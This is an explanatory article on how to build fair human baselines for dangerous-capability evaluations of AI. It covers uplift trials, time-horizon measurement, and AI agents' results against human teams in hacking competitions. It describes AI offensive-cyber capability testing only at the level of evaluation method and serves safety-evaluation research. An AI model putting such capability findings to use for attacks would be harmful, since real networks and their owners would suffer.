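# Human baselines in tests of dangerous AI capabilities: how to make the comparison fair

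## What a human baseline is for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, or can help a person do it. The standard concerns are breaking into computer networks and making biological weapons. Leading AI companies have committed to running such tests regularly, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, calls these evaluations a key component of the companies' safety policies and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

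Most tests of dangerous capabilities produce a score, and evaluators need a human baseline to interpret it. A human baseline is the measured or estimated performance of a defined group of people on the same task as the AI system. Suppose an AI system solves 60% of a set of hacking challenges. These are typically capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the participant has to find a secret string hidden in a deliberately vulnerable computer system. The AI system is well short of professional hackers if they solve 95% of the set, and far ahead of them if they solve 30%. If beginners also solve 60%, the set was probably too easy to reveal anything dangerous.

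Human baselines can be surprisingly low. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience scored 38% on its open-ended biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. A score of 50% on either set therefore beats the expert baseline, though a reader used to school marks would take it for a failure. The best models exceeded the expert baseline by up to 60%, which in biology means a score of about 61%.

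A baseline can also set the capability limit that a model must not exceed. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. In its example, the developer claims that the model cannot raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or above. Checking that claim requires some idea of how both kinds of people score on the same tasks with only internet search to help them.

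Some claims about danger depend less on human data. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged that its Astra model had crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human guidance. OpenAI's evidence came from automated benchmarks and expert-led assessments, and included a working chain of attacks on a hardened browser. Such a chain is alarming whatever a human would have scored, but it doesn't show how much the model adds to what skilled attackers can already do. For chemical and biological tests, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers who skip the human baseline to explain why and to offer another point of comparison.

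### Three uses of human data

In a head-to-head comparison, people and an AI system attempt the same task separately and the evaluator compares their results. The result shows whether the system did better or worse than that group, on those tasks, under those conditions. Using it to make a general claim of "human-level" ability is risky because, as *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues, such claims depend on the benchmark and on which humans took it.

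A head-to-head comparison also cannot show what a person would achieve with the system's help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study in which a model's accuracy on its own poorly predicted how well people did when working with it. In another, AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks, although the programmers believed the tools were making them more productive.

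An uplift trial measures how much AI helps people by comparing those who have it with a control group of similar people who do not. In one such study, the UK AI Security Institute had non-experts write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people with AI models as for a control group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so how much the success rate rises depends on the control group's rate. Hypothetically, if 20% of the control group had succeeded, the result would imply a 54% success rate with AI, and if only 5% had succeeded, it would imply about 20%.

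An uplift trial cannot show what the system does without a person operating it. Goemans and colleagues keep automated tests alongside uplift experiments because a technically skilled attacker could build an agent around the model, and that agent might be more capable than the attacker chatting with the model directly.

Evaluators also use human time to measure how hard a task is. Experts do the task against a clock, or estimate how long it would take, and the evaluator then finds the longest tasks that a model can complete. Researchers call this length the model's time horizon. On the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, the time horizon at a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. These are the times a human expert needs, and a model might finish a "one-hour" task in three minutes or take all night. The time horizon also cannot predict whether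 a human or a model will do better on a particular task. The Institute cautioned in May 2026 that AI struggles with some tasks people do quickly and easily completes others they find hard. It had timed experts on only a little over a third of its narrower cyber tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

### Skill, speed and competence

Here, skill means what a participant can achieve given enough resources, and speed means how quickly the participant achieves it. Any test with a time limit mixes the two. A slow expert and a fast but mediocre participant may produce equally good work in an hour, and only a longer test would reveal the difference in skill.

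*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) reports that CAI, an automated hacking agent, consistently solved competition challenges 37% faster than elite human teams but did not match human strategic reasoning. CAI's developers appear to have written the paper, so the speed claim deserves some caution. The admission about strategy is easier to believe because it runs against their interest.

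A participant may fail a test despite having the knowledge it requires. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the underlying knowledge of a person, animal or machine, and performance, what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who gets lost in a sentence with three nested clauses still knows English grammar but has run out of working memory. Babies drop toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall, yet they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one that rests on a surface. This suggests that they do expect things to fall but have poor control of their hands.

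The distinction can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but their vocal tract might have been the only reason. So researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim sign language, which does not depend on the vocal tract. He picked up some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone argues that this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence.

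He proposes taking comparable care with machines by giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or giving each a version of the task suited to it. Most of his cases come from image recognition, but the problem also affects language models. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Hu and Frank's finding that side demands of a task can hide what a model is capable of. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared an agent called ARTEMIS with penetration testers, the professionals whom organisations hire to attack their own systems. One of the agent's main weaknesses was that it could not operate a web browser by pointing and clicking. Missing a flaw for that reason is little evidence of how much the agent knows about hacking, and an attacker who gave it a working browser might see a different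 result.

Skill is a level of achievement, which an evaluator can try to measure by giving the test-taker ample resources, while competence is an inference about what explains that achievement. Firestone says he is interested in whether machines process information as people do, and that building capable machines is a separate goal. An evaluator of danger can largely ignore whether a system works as a person does, because a break-in at a hospital is harmful even if the system uses a method no human would.

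### What "fair" means

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a study of contests between people and game-playing programs, starts from a common view in sport that a competition is unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. It lists ways this can happen, including differences in what each side can see, which actions it can take and how fast, how much it has practised, how much computing power it has, and whether it suffers from nerves or fatigue. It concludes that matching everything would require a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. The evaluator therefore has to choose what to match, and should base that choice on what the result is supposed to prove.

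A sensible minimum for a head-to-head comparison is the one in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which is to give both sides the same instructions, response format and access to external tools. The same conditions can still affect the two sides differently. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that a program, unlike a person, can repeat a task many times without tiring. Human performance also has to be measured. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. In a test of dangerous capabilities, that habit would produce false reassurance, because the model would fall short of a standard that real experts don't meet either.

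A fair uplift trial compares two groups of people who are alike in skill and motivation and have the same time and tools, apart from the AI. The model doesn't need a handicap, because its speed is part of the help being tested. When human time is used to measure a task's difficulty, the comparison is fair if the people timed know the field, understand the instructions and are trying to finish, so that their time reflects the task. An hour spent looking for a misplaced password would make the task look harder than it is.

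### The dispute over machine speed

On one view, machine speed distorts a test of ability, and the evaluator should control for it. If an agent wins because it tries a thousand things while a person tries forty, the win may reflect speed more than understanding. Firestone makes a similar point about video games, where a machine player may see the whole map at all times, calculate at a machine's level and react faster than any human. Any of these advantages could explain play that human experts find strange. Some designers of game contests have therefore slowed their programs' reactions.

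On the other view, an AI's speed is part of the danger, so the result should reflect it. Canaan and colleagues, though concerned about unfair comparisons, observe that rapid action can seem unfair in a game and yet be "extremely desirable" in a real problem. Speed is useful to attackers in this way, and a company whose network is breached is harmed whether or not a human could have worked as fast. Goemans and colleagues likewise want future assessments of AI help to count larger-scale and more frequent attacks, as well as more skilful ones.

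These positions conflict only if one score has to serve both. People who want to control for speed are trying to find out what the system understands, and so how it might do on harder tasks where extra attempts stop helping. People who want speed left in are trying to forecast what happens when someone uses the system as it is. A speed-limited score would understate what the system can do in actual use, while an unlimited score can mislead about its understanding and its performance on harder tasks, particularly where a few wrong guesses lock the account. The choice of score should therefore take into account how much speed contributes to success in the task being tested. Speed may help a great deal in searching a large network, but it helps less in a biology laboratory, where getting advice in seconds does not make cells grow any faster.

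In this invented example, the result depends on whether the human and the agent are compared at equal commands, cost or time. A practice network hides ten flags. A penetration tester works for eight hours at 40 commands an hour, costs $60 an hour and finds six flags. An agent issues 1,000 commands an hour and costs $240 an hour. It has found two flags after 320 commands, six after 2,000 and nine after 8,000.

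| Held equal | Person | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: 8 hours | 6 flags | 9 flags, for $1,920 | Agent wins |
| Cost: $480 | 6 flags | 6 flags, in 2 hours | Tie |
| Actions: 320 commands | 6 flags | 2 flags, in 19 minutes | Person wins |

The agent behaves identically in every row, but the evaluator reads its record at a different point in each. The first row matters to a defender with one day to fix a hole, the second to a criminal with $480 to spend, and the third when each command risks setting off an alarm. Evaluators already score real agents this way. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts a hacking challenge as solved at a given budget only if the agent's spending on it stayed within that budget, and scores defensive investigations against a cap on tool calls.

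The tie depends on the agent's price. The person's $60 an hour is roughly the average American penetration tester's salary given in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, but the cheaper of the two ARTEMIS set-ups in that study cost $18.21 an hour. At that rate, $480 would buy the invented agent more than 26 hours, and it would win instead of tying.

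None of the rows shows who is more skilled. To measure that, the evaluator would have to let both sides continue until neither made progress. Suppose the agent stalls at nine flags however long it runs, while the person, given two weeks, finds all ten. On this network, the person is then more skilled, but the agent is faster because it reached six flags in a quarter of the time. The person is the greater threat if the tenth flag is on the machine that controls the power supply, whereas the agent is the greater threat if the other nine are on machines that hold customer records.

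## Which people to compare with

In the first half of 2025, the AI company Anthropic entered its model Claude in several hacking competitions meant for people. Claude came 297th of 10,460 teams at picoCTF, a contest for high-school students, which put it in the top 3%. A few weeks later it solved no problems at PlaidCTF or in the qualifying round for DEF CON, two of the hardest contests. In June it finished 39th of about 180 teams, roughly the top 22%, at an invitation-only event for technology companies. These results come from Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025). The harder contests also set harder problems, so the opponents don't explain the whole spread. Still, an evaluator who saw only one of these results would have formed a very different idea of how Claude compares with human hackers depending on which one it was.

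Besides skill, the people can differ in whether they work alone or in teams, whether they do it for pay, a prize or fun, and how much they have practiced this kind of puzzle. Hacking competitions provide a lot of evidence on these choices, because thousands of people and some AI systems have attempted the same new challenges.

### Teams that never played

In March 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests the hacking abilities of AI systems, ran AI tracks at two competitions with Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking contests and sells security training. The first, AI vs. Humans, gave teams 48 hours to solve 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that 403 teams registered and 158 solved at least one challenge. The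 best AI entrant, the agent CAI, solved 19 and came 20th. The second event, Cyber Apocalypse, was much larger and more varied. There, 8,129 teams registered and 3,994 solved at least one challenge. CAI solved 20 of the 62 challenges and came 859th.

Petrov and Volkov report each rank as a percentage of two groups. Among all registered teams, CAI was in the top 5% at the first event and the top 10% at the second. Among teams that had solved at least one challenge, it was in the top 13% and the top 21%. The table gives the unrounded percentages, along with those for Claude at picoCTF and for React&Plan, one of Palisade's own agents.

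| Event and AI entrant | Challenges solved | Rank | Position among registered teams | Position among teams that solved something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans, CAI | 19 of 20 | 20th | top 5.0% | top 12.7% |
| Cyber Apocalypse, CAI | 20 of 62 | 859th | top 10.6% | top 21.5% |
| Cyber Apocalypse, React&Plan | 2 of 62 | 3,199th | top 39.4% | top 80.1% |
| picoCTF, Claude | 32 of 41 | 297th | top 2.8% | top 4.5% |

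More than half of the registered teams at Cyber Apocalypse scored zero, so solving one challenge was enough to place in the top half. The AI agent React&Plan solved two of the 62 challenges and finished ahead of about 60% of the registered teams, but ahead of only about 20% of the teams that solved anything. Petrov and Volkov conclude that the best AI there, CAI, "outperforms 90% humans", but the 90% are teams, and more than half of the teams that CAI beat had solved nothing.

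Excluding every team that scored zero overcorrects, because some of those teams tried and failed. Anthropic defends Claude's zero at PlaidCTF by pointing out that about 70% of the teams also solved nothing. The best denominator is the number of teams that attempted at least one challenge. Hack The Box published this number for NeuroGrid, a competition it held in November 2025, where 1,337 human-only teams registered, 958 attempted at least one challenge and 441 solved at least one. Petrov and Volkov don't give this number for their two events, so the fair figure for CAI lies between the top 5% and the top 13% at the first event, and between the top 11% and the top 22% at the second.

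CAI's ranks have other problems that changing the denominator would not fix. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges at the first event. CAI solved 19, so it finished directly behind those teams and, on speed, ahead of everyone else who had solved 19. Because the best teams ran out of challenges, the event could not show how much better than CAI they were. Palisade had also set the difficulty so that React&Plan would solve about half of the challenges, and had chosen ones that an agent could complete without connecting to other machines.

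Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), who built the agent CAI, report in *Cybersecurity AI* that it was in 22nd place at Cyber Apocalypse when they switched it off, three hours into an event that lasted for days. Neither that rank nor its final rank is a good guide to CAI's ability, since many human teams had probably barely started after three hours, and by the end CAI had been idle for most of the contest.

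### Who counts as an expert

The choice of people also affects estimates of an AI system's time horizon, because it is measured in human working time. Petrov and Volkov estimated a time horizon at a 50% success rate from the Cyber Apocalypse competition, timing human teams from first opening a challenge to submitting the flag. Anyone could enter, from casual players to professionals, so Petrov and Volkov had to decide whose times to use. They measured a team's expertise by its final position and repeated the calculation for several cut-offs.

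The cut-off for who counts as an expert affects an AI system's measured time horizon. Suppose a kind of challenge takes the top 1% of teams 30 minutes and the top half of teams two hours. An AI system that solves half of these challenges has a time horizon of 30 minutes if the top 1% are the experts, and two hours if the top half are.

Palisade's headline estimate was about one hour. Petrov and Volkov link this to the median participant in their text, but their chart uses the top 1% of human teams. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* gives a value of 1.3 hours from that chart. Estimates from the other cut-offs were of a similar order of magnitude, which is some reassurance about the rough size of the figure, although such estimates can still differ severalfold.

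Choosing the experts from the event's own leaderboard probably makes them look faster than they are. A team can reach the top 1% through skill, but also because the challenges happened to suit it or it had more members. On a new set of challenges, some of that luck would disappear. An independent sign of expertise, such as results in earlier contests or a relevant job, would avoid the problem. Under the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, evaluators should report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the evaluator recruited them and, for anyone described as an expert, their field of expertise. The organisers of an open contest can usually supply only the number of participants.

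### Teams, motives and practice

A leaderboard entry can represent one person or dozens. Cyber Apocalypse had an average of 2.3 players per team. At AI vs. Humans, many of the top teams had five members, but a team of two came second. *Neurogrid CTF* lists a solo player, diemoeve, among the top four finishers in NeuroGrid's human-only event. The joint Brazilian team in the 2026 qualifying round for DEF CON had roughly 73 participants, according to CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026).

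Teams do well partly because they cover more subjects. A specialist in cryptography may not know how to attack a vulnerable website, but a teammate can take over. An AI system that knows something about every subject will therefore tend to look better against individuals than against teams, particularly on a varied set of challenges. The right comparison depends on whether the attacker is a lone criminal, for whom five specialists are too strong a baseline, or a government's hacking unit, for which one person is too weak.

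Contest players also differ in how hard they try. Signing up for a free online event requires no commitment, which probably explains many of the zeros at Palisade's events. A prize motivates the best teams but does little for a team that expects to come 500th. Evaluators who want full effort from everyone can pay each participant. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in AI research rather than hacking, has an unusually demanding design. It recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks and paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. A best-attempt baseline tends to rise as more experts try the task, so evaluators need to report the number of attempts with the score.

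*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. That makes sense for a general comparison, but it would be close to useless in a test of hacking. Most such adults would presumably solve none of the harder challenges, so any agent that solved one would look superhuman.

The evidence on practice is mixed. Some human teams at AI vs. Humans kept pace with the agents, and when Palisade asked how, they credited long experience as competitive players and familiarity with the standard techniques. Repeat players at picoCTF seem to have benefited from practice too. In *Skill or Shortcut*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) found that of 800 people who returned for a second competition before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their position relative to the field. Some of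 that improvement may reflect enthusiasm rather than practice, since people who did badly and disliked the competition had less reason to come back.

In a university cybersecurity contest, by contrast, eight of the ten highest-scoring individuals had attended two or fewer contests before, and four of them were competing for the first time (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*). But nearly all of these newcomers had at least an intermediate knowledge of the subject, and everyone in the study had an AI assistant, which may have made up for inexperience with the format. Perhaps people need knowledge of the subject to solve a challenge at all, while practice mainly makes them faster. If so, professionals who have never entered a hacking contest are at a disadvantage mostly when time is short, and an evaluator could help by giving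 them practice challenges first.

### People with agents against people without

In NeuroGrid, AI-agent teams and human-only teams worked on the same 36 challenges in parallel events, but the size of the AI teams' advantage depended on which teams were compared. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares the 120 AI-agent teams and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge. On average, an AI team was 3.2 times as likely as a human team to solve a given challenge. The ratio fell to 2.84 among the top 25% of teams, 2.3 among the top 10% and 1.69 among the top 5%. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32.

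Among higher-ranked teams, the AI teams had a smaller lead in challenges solved but a larger lead in speed. Among all the teams that solved a given challenge, the AI teams were about 1.4 times as fast. In the top 10% they were nearly three times as fast, and in the top 5% about four times. *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, a trade-press account from Help Net Security, says the AI teams were slightly slower on average, which contradicts Hack The Box's own figures. By Hack The Box's figures, the AI and human teams at the top differed mostly in speed, while those further down differed in which challenges they could solve.

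The ratio of 3.2 overstates even the difference lower down. Of the 120 AI teams, 87 solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 of the 958 human teams. Leaving out the teams that solved nothing lowers the ratio to about 2.0. Hack The Box reports that, among teams with at least one solve, AI teams completed 27% of the challenges and human teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7. The gap between 2.0 and 1.7 presumably comes from the averaging. Hack The Box took the mean of the ratios for each challenge, so a challenge that very few people solved can raise the result a lot.

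None of these figures measures autonomous AI, because people supervised the agents. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025), whose entry came fifth, describes launching the agents, watching for them to stop, and prompting them to try something new when they stopped without a solution. He also switched between several models during the event and, for five challenges, worked with a model interactively in a code editor. He says he solved nothing by hand, which may well be true, but he contributed to the result by deciding when to persist and which model to use.

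NeuroGrid didn't randomly assign players to have an agent or go without, so it isn't an uplift trial either. Entrants in the AI event built or ran hacking agents and wanted a share of $50,000 in prizes, and they may have been better hackers than the average entrant in the human-only event. The ratio of 3.2 therefore combines the effect of the AI with the effect of any differences between the two groups. Hack The Box wrote the report for security managers, to whom it also sells training, and it advises them to invest in "AI-fluent" staff.

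Tang and colleagues tested agents that ran without supervision. They tried 12 combinations of agent software and model on the 17 new challenges in their university contest. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place even though the human players had AI help. But this was the best of 12 attempts, and of the 41 people they studied, 34 were undergraduates, 17 had never entered a contest before, and only three rated as experts. Second place is good evidence that an agent can outperform most students, but weak evidence about how it would do against professionals.

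### The disappearing human-only field

By 2026 an evaluator could no longer assume that strong human players were working without AI. That May, Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a competition for company teams, allowed everyone to use AI as an assistant. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* counts 93 accounts that 54 teams had designated for AI agents. Agent accounts appeared on 17 of the top 25 teams but only 33 of the top 100. Hack The Box rightly does not conclude that the agents caused the high placings, since strong teams may adopt new tools first, but the cause hardly matters for a human baseline. The other eight teams in the top 25 had no agent account, but their members could still have asked a chatbot to write scripts or suggest ideas, so an evaluator cannot treat them as a human-only group.

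Teams have also become faster. The median solve came 26.1 hours into Hack The Box's business competition in 2024 and 13.8 hours in 2026, and the number of teams that completed every challenge rose from 2 to 15. The challenges and entrants also changed, so AI is only one possible reason. Results at picoCTF changed more abruptly. From 2021 to 2025, the teams ranked 6th to 50th solved between 71% and 92% of the hard challenges. In 2026 they solved all of them, and the top 50 teams finished with the same score. Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most plausible main cause, although their records don't show which tools anyone used. An evaluator who used those 50 teams as the human baseline would be comparing one AI system with an unknown mixture of people and other AI systems.

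Banning AI doesn't reliably stop contestants from using it. The organisers of the 2026 RITSEC contest forbade players to use AI to solve challenges and enforced the rule strictly. sylvie (2026), who led the work on the challenges, reports in *ritsec 2026* that the organisers disqualified a little over 100 of about 800 teams, though they had time to check only the top of the leaderboard. Most of the disqualified teams gave themselves away by submitting plausible-looking flags that a model had invented. Of the top 50 teams in the world rankings, 36 took part, and the organisers disqualified 28 of those 36. In some teams, most members had followed the rules but a few had lied to their teammates.

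A human-only field is still possible on a small scale. The Swiss university EPFL banned AI at the final of its LakeCTF contest, where 80 players in ten teams competed for eight hours. They were all at one site, which makes a ban easier to enforce. KalmarCTF, another 2026 contest that sylvie describes, had a separate scoreboard for teams that declared they had made little use of AI. That scoreboard had no prizes, so teams had little reason to lie. Results from before 2023 were also achieved without modern AI, but the solutions to those challenges may be in a model's training data.

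### Whether a large field makes up for self-selection

A large open contest partly addresses these problems. It averages out luck and gives a range of results instead of a single score. The best few of 8,000 teams are also likely to be very good, regardless of who else enters.

Adding more volunteers does not correct for who volunteers. picoCTF had nearly 60 times as many teams as the invitation-only event for technology companies, and Claude placed far higher in picoCTF. For comparing Claude with professional security staff, the 180 invited teams are much better evidence. An evaluator also cannot adjust a large field to resemble the right population without knowing who the players are. Tang and colleagues surveyed their 41 participants about their studies, subject knowledge and past contests, so we can say more precisely whom an agent beat in their small contest than in Cyber Apocalypse,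 which had 18,369 players.

Even in a large competition, the top performers can safely stand in for the best humans only if elite teams take part and the challenges are hard enough to test their limits. AI vs. Humans had 19 perfect scores, so its challenges were not hard enough.

### Matching the group to the threat

The evaluator should choose participants who match the claim being tested. If a developer claims that its model won't turn novices into capable hackers, the test needs novices, as in the study behind RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Contest veterans with the same model are a poor substitute. Tang and colleagues found that experienced players gave the AI detailed technical instructions, while novices wrote vague prompts and often repeated them, hoping for a better answer. Beginners at hacking contests are a closer match, though they are more motivated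 than most. In ordinary years before 2025, between 20% and 26% of active first-time players at picoCTF solved at least one hard challenge. An attacker with no training might be just as motivated, so motivated beginners are probably better for this purpose than a random sample of adults.

A claim about professional attacks needs a baseline of working professionals, such as the ten penetration testers in the ARTEMIS study, or teams of them if the attackers work in teams. Elite players would be too strong a baseline for this claim. The best human team at NeuroGrid beat the best AI team by 36 challenges to 32, but that result should not reassure a hospital whose security staff are far below the top 5%.

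To test a claim that a system is superhuman, or a developer's assurance that it is not, the evaluator should compare it with the best people available, who need a strong reason to try and practice in the test's format. The system's results should also be recent. Claude's failures at PlaidCTF and DEF CON in spring 2025 are weak evidence about current models. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. In the same month, Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) noted that AI still could not solve most of the challenges on its own at DEF CON or at hxp, another elite contest. To count as superhuman, a system that could solve them would still have to beat the teams that enter those contests, and the evaluator would have to find out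 how much AI those teams were using.

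## Measuring how long people take

Two competent people can take very different amounts of time over the same task, depending on what they already know. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave outside contractors some real faults to fix from one of their organisation's code repositories. One fault took a maintainer of the code 5 minutes to fix, and it took a contractor, a skilled professional who was new to the code, 81 minutes. Both repairs earned full marks.

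Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, introduced the time-horizon method that several cyber evaluators have since copied. The method rates tasks by how long people take to do them, so any mistake in timing people carries over into the AI system's result. METR used about 170 tasks, ranging from one-second choices to software projects of up to 30 hours, and collected more than 800 timed human attempts totalling 2,529 hours.

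### When the clock starts and stops

An evaluator has to decide whether to count the time people spend reading instructions. On short tasks, this choice can change the result severalfold. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task rated at ten minutes may therefore contain only two and a half minutes of problem-solving. METR's usual set-up added seconds or tens of seconds, which would have made up most of the measured time on a two-second task. So for its shortest tasks, METR built a separate web page that started the timer after the general instructions and stopped it when the person chose an answer.

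Installing tools and connecting to a practice network have little to do with how hard a target is to hack, so the evaluator should finish both before timing starts. METR's contractors worked in the same software environment as the agents, but they still spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant facts, such as how to forward a network port. That time should count, because working hackers look things up too.

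Time spent learning the target is harder to classify. On the few repository faults that Kwa and colleagues tried, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and the AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, therefore advises reading a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project. In hacking, the newcomer's time suits an attacker who starts with only a company's web address, but it is too long for a disgruntled employee or a group that has spent a month studying the network.

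Wall-clock time runs from start to finish, including breaks, while active time counts only the periods when a participant is recorded as working. If a penetration tester opens a challenge at 10 p.m., works for an hour, sleeps, and solves it at 8 a.m. after another hour's work, the wall-clock time is ten hours and the active time is two. An evaluator who used the wall-clock figure would rate the challenge as five times longer than it was, which would make any model that solved it look more impressive. Petrov and Volkov's competition times have this weakness, because at an event lasting days the gap between opening a challenge and submitting the flag can include sleep, meals and work on other challenges.

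Active time can be hard to measure. Activity-tracking software may count ten minutes spent studying machine code as a pause if the person doesn't touch the keyboard. METR recorded its contractors' screens and audio, mainly to prevent cheating, and a reviewer can use such recordings to settle doubtful cases. Active time is the better measure of a task's difficulty, but wall-clock time is more useful to a defender who wants to know whether an intruder will get in by a certain date.

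It is easy to tell when someone has finished a capture-the-flag challenge, because the system either accepts the flag or rejects it. Many software tasks produce a score, so METR told contractors what score to reach. METR allowed only one answer on its one-step multiple-choice tasks, since otherwise people could have kept guessing until they were right.

How the evaluator pays people affects when they stop working on a task. METR offered contractors bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others, which discouraged dawdling. But Kwa and colleagues found that the bonuses also gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

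### When people do not finish

A timed test usually has a limit, and some people will still be working when they reach it. Their times are censored, meaning that the evaluator knows only that each one exceeds the limit.

Suppose five experts each get five hours to break into a practice system. One succeeds after one hour, another after four hours, and the other three do not finish. The geometric mean of the two finishing times is two hours (multiply them and take the square root). But the median expert is the third fastest of the five, who did not finish, so the group's median is more than five hours. An evaluator who uses only the finishers' times will record this as a two-hour task, even though most of the experts did not finish it in five.

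Counting each unfinished attempt as exactly five hours raises the geometric mean to about 3.5 hours, which is a minimum because all three people would have needed longer. The evaluator can also assume that the times follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Kwa and colleagues found that this was roughly true of their own timings. Fitting this distribution to the two finishing times and the three times known only to exceed five hours gives a median of about seven hours. An estimate from five people is very rough, but seven hours, unlike two, is consistent with three of them not finishing within five hours.

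METR sets the length of most tasks at the geometric mean time of people's successful attempts, leaving out the failed ones. For its longer tasks, it had 286 successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues give the total number of attempts at these tasks as 558 in one place and about 460 in another, so the success rate was between about 51% and 62%.

They had two reasons for dropping the rest. Estimating for every task how the chance of success rises with time would have taken far more attempts than they could collect. They also wanted to exclude kinds of failure that models don't have, such as when a contractor got bored, was interrupted or lacked the expertise for that task. The second reason is sound up to a point, because a web specialist's failure on a cryptography problem is poor evidence about how long a cryptographer would need.

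Some attempts do fail because of the task itself, though, and dropping those makes the task look shorter than it is. A model's time horizon then comes out too short as well, because a model that completes a seven-hour task may get credit for only a two-hour one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be worst on the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

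*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a critique by someone who wrote one of METR's tasks, shows how much information can be lost by counting only successful attempts. METR in effect stopped most contractors at eight hours. If one task takes 1 to 10 hours and another takes 1 to 100, with every length in each range equally likely, the successful attempts at both will be spread evenly between one and eight hours. Both tasks will then be rated at about four hours, although their true medians are 5.5 and 50.5 hours. The completion rates, 78% and 7%, would reveal the difference, which is a good reason to publish the completion rate alongside each reported time.

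The failures also make the contractors look weak. When Kwa and colleagues calculated the contractors' 50% time horizon by the method they use for models, they got about 90 minutes, although one might expect around eight hours because METR paid for up to eight hours a task. The same paper puts OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes, which would place it ahead of the people whose times it is measured against. Kwa and colleagues think the pay scheme makes the contractors' figure artificially low, and they warn against comparing it directly with a model's. They are probably right, but we still don't know how many of the failures were genuine.

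For seven machine-learning research tasks, METR avoided the problem by fixing the time instead of the goal. Contractors had eight hours to get the best score they could, and METR used the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark for an "eight-hour task". Everyone produces a usable result under this design, but it works only where partial success is meaningful. It doesn't suit hacking challenges, where finding part of a flag doesn't count.

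### Four sources of human times

Timed attempts are the best source because the evaluator chooses the people and sets the timing rules, but they are expensive. A co-author of the METR paper, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said timing the tasks cost over $150,000. Even paid participants may not suit the task. METR's contractors had about five years' relevant experience on average, but according to METR those attempting cybersecurity tasks had less than those attempting software tasks, so their times may be longer than an experienced hacker's.

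A free alternative is to use the time the first team took to solve each challenge in a competition. Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from professional-level competitions, includes these times, which range from 2 minutes to 25 hours. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, used them as his main evidence of how long hacking takes people. A reader objected that these times show how long the fastest team took, not a typical expert, and Peters agreed.

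A first-solve time depends on how many teams enter. More teams can lower it but never raise it, so the same challenge would appear to take less time after a popular contest than after an obscure one. The winners are also usually a team, and if three people worked on the challenge for an hour, one expert might have needed up to three hours. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* defines a "hacking horizon" by the time that a team of five top professionals would need, so an hour on that scale may be several hours on METR's.

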